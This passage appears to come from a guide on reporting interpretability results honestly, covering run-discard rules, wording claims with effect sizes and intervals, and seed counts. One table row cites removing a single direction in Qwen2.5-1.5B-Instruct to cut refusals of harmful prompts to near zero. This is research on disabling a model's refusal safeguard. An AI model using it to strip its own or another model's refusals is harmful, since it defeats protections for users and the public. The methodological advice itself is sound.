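Krishnamachari recommends writing the rule for discarding runs before seeing any results and never discarding a run because of its score. A crash may itself be a result, so if two of ten fine-tunes diverge, the paper should report the failure rate along with the average of the other eight. Reporting the compute used on failed runs also helps other researchers plan a realistic budget.

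### Wording the claim

Krishnamachari suggests reporting the size of an effect first, then its interval, then the conditions under which it holds, and the p-value last. The sentences on the right follow that order, using results from the steering example and from Leung.

| Overclaim | What the data support |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Italian answers reliably creates a vector for Italian food. | In five fine-tunes of OLMo2-1B, the vector raised mentions of Italian food by 0 to 12 points (mean 6, 95% interval 0.4 to 11.6). |
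| The method works whatever the seed. | The method worked with all three seeds we tried, which is compatible with a success rate as low as 37%. |
| Steering has no effect on mentions of Italian food. | The average change over three seeds was 0 points (90% interval −6.7 to 6.7), so we can't rule out a change of several points either way. |
| A single direction controls refusal in language models. | In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, removing one direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts to 0% and 12% in two data draws, compared with 100% when we removed a random direction. |

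In the last claim, Leung concludes only that one direction is enough to change whether the model refuses, and does not conclude that the model stores refusal along that direction.

### When one seed is enough

One training seed is enough for an existence proof, a counterexample or a claim about a single released model. Researchers often have no alternative because, as Trott points out, most developers publish only one version of each model. Trott suggests Pythia and OLMo 2 to researchers who need more.

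A large test set can't replace multiple seeds when a claim extends beyond the vector tested. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses one fixed seed for its steering experiments and relies on 617 test items for statistical power. That is reasonable for a claim about one vector in one model, but the items can't show how much the vector would change with different training texts. The paper's probing experiments used three seeds, and most scores barely changed between them, but the standard deviation was about 0.20 when probes for two of the models were tested on a different dataset.

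One placebo draw is also sometimes enough, but more draws are needed to know whether it was. Xu first ablated one random set of heads in each of several models with about a billion active weights, and later tried eight more sets in each. Accuracy varied by about one percentage point in OLMo 1B, so the first draw was representative, but it varied by about 12 points in a related model, OLMoE.

Researchers who used only one seed can say so in two sentences: "We studied one fine-tuned model (training seed 42). The interval reflects variation between prompts, and we don't know how much the result would change with another training seed."
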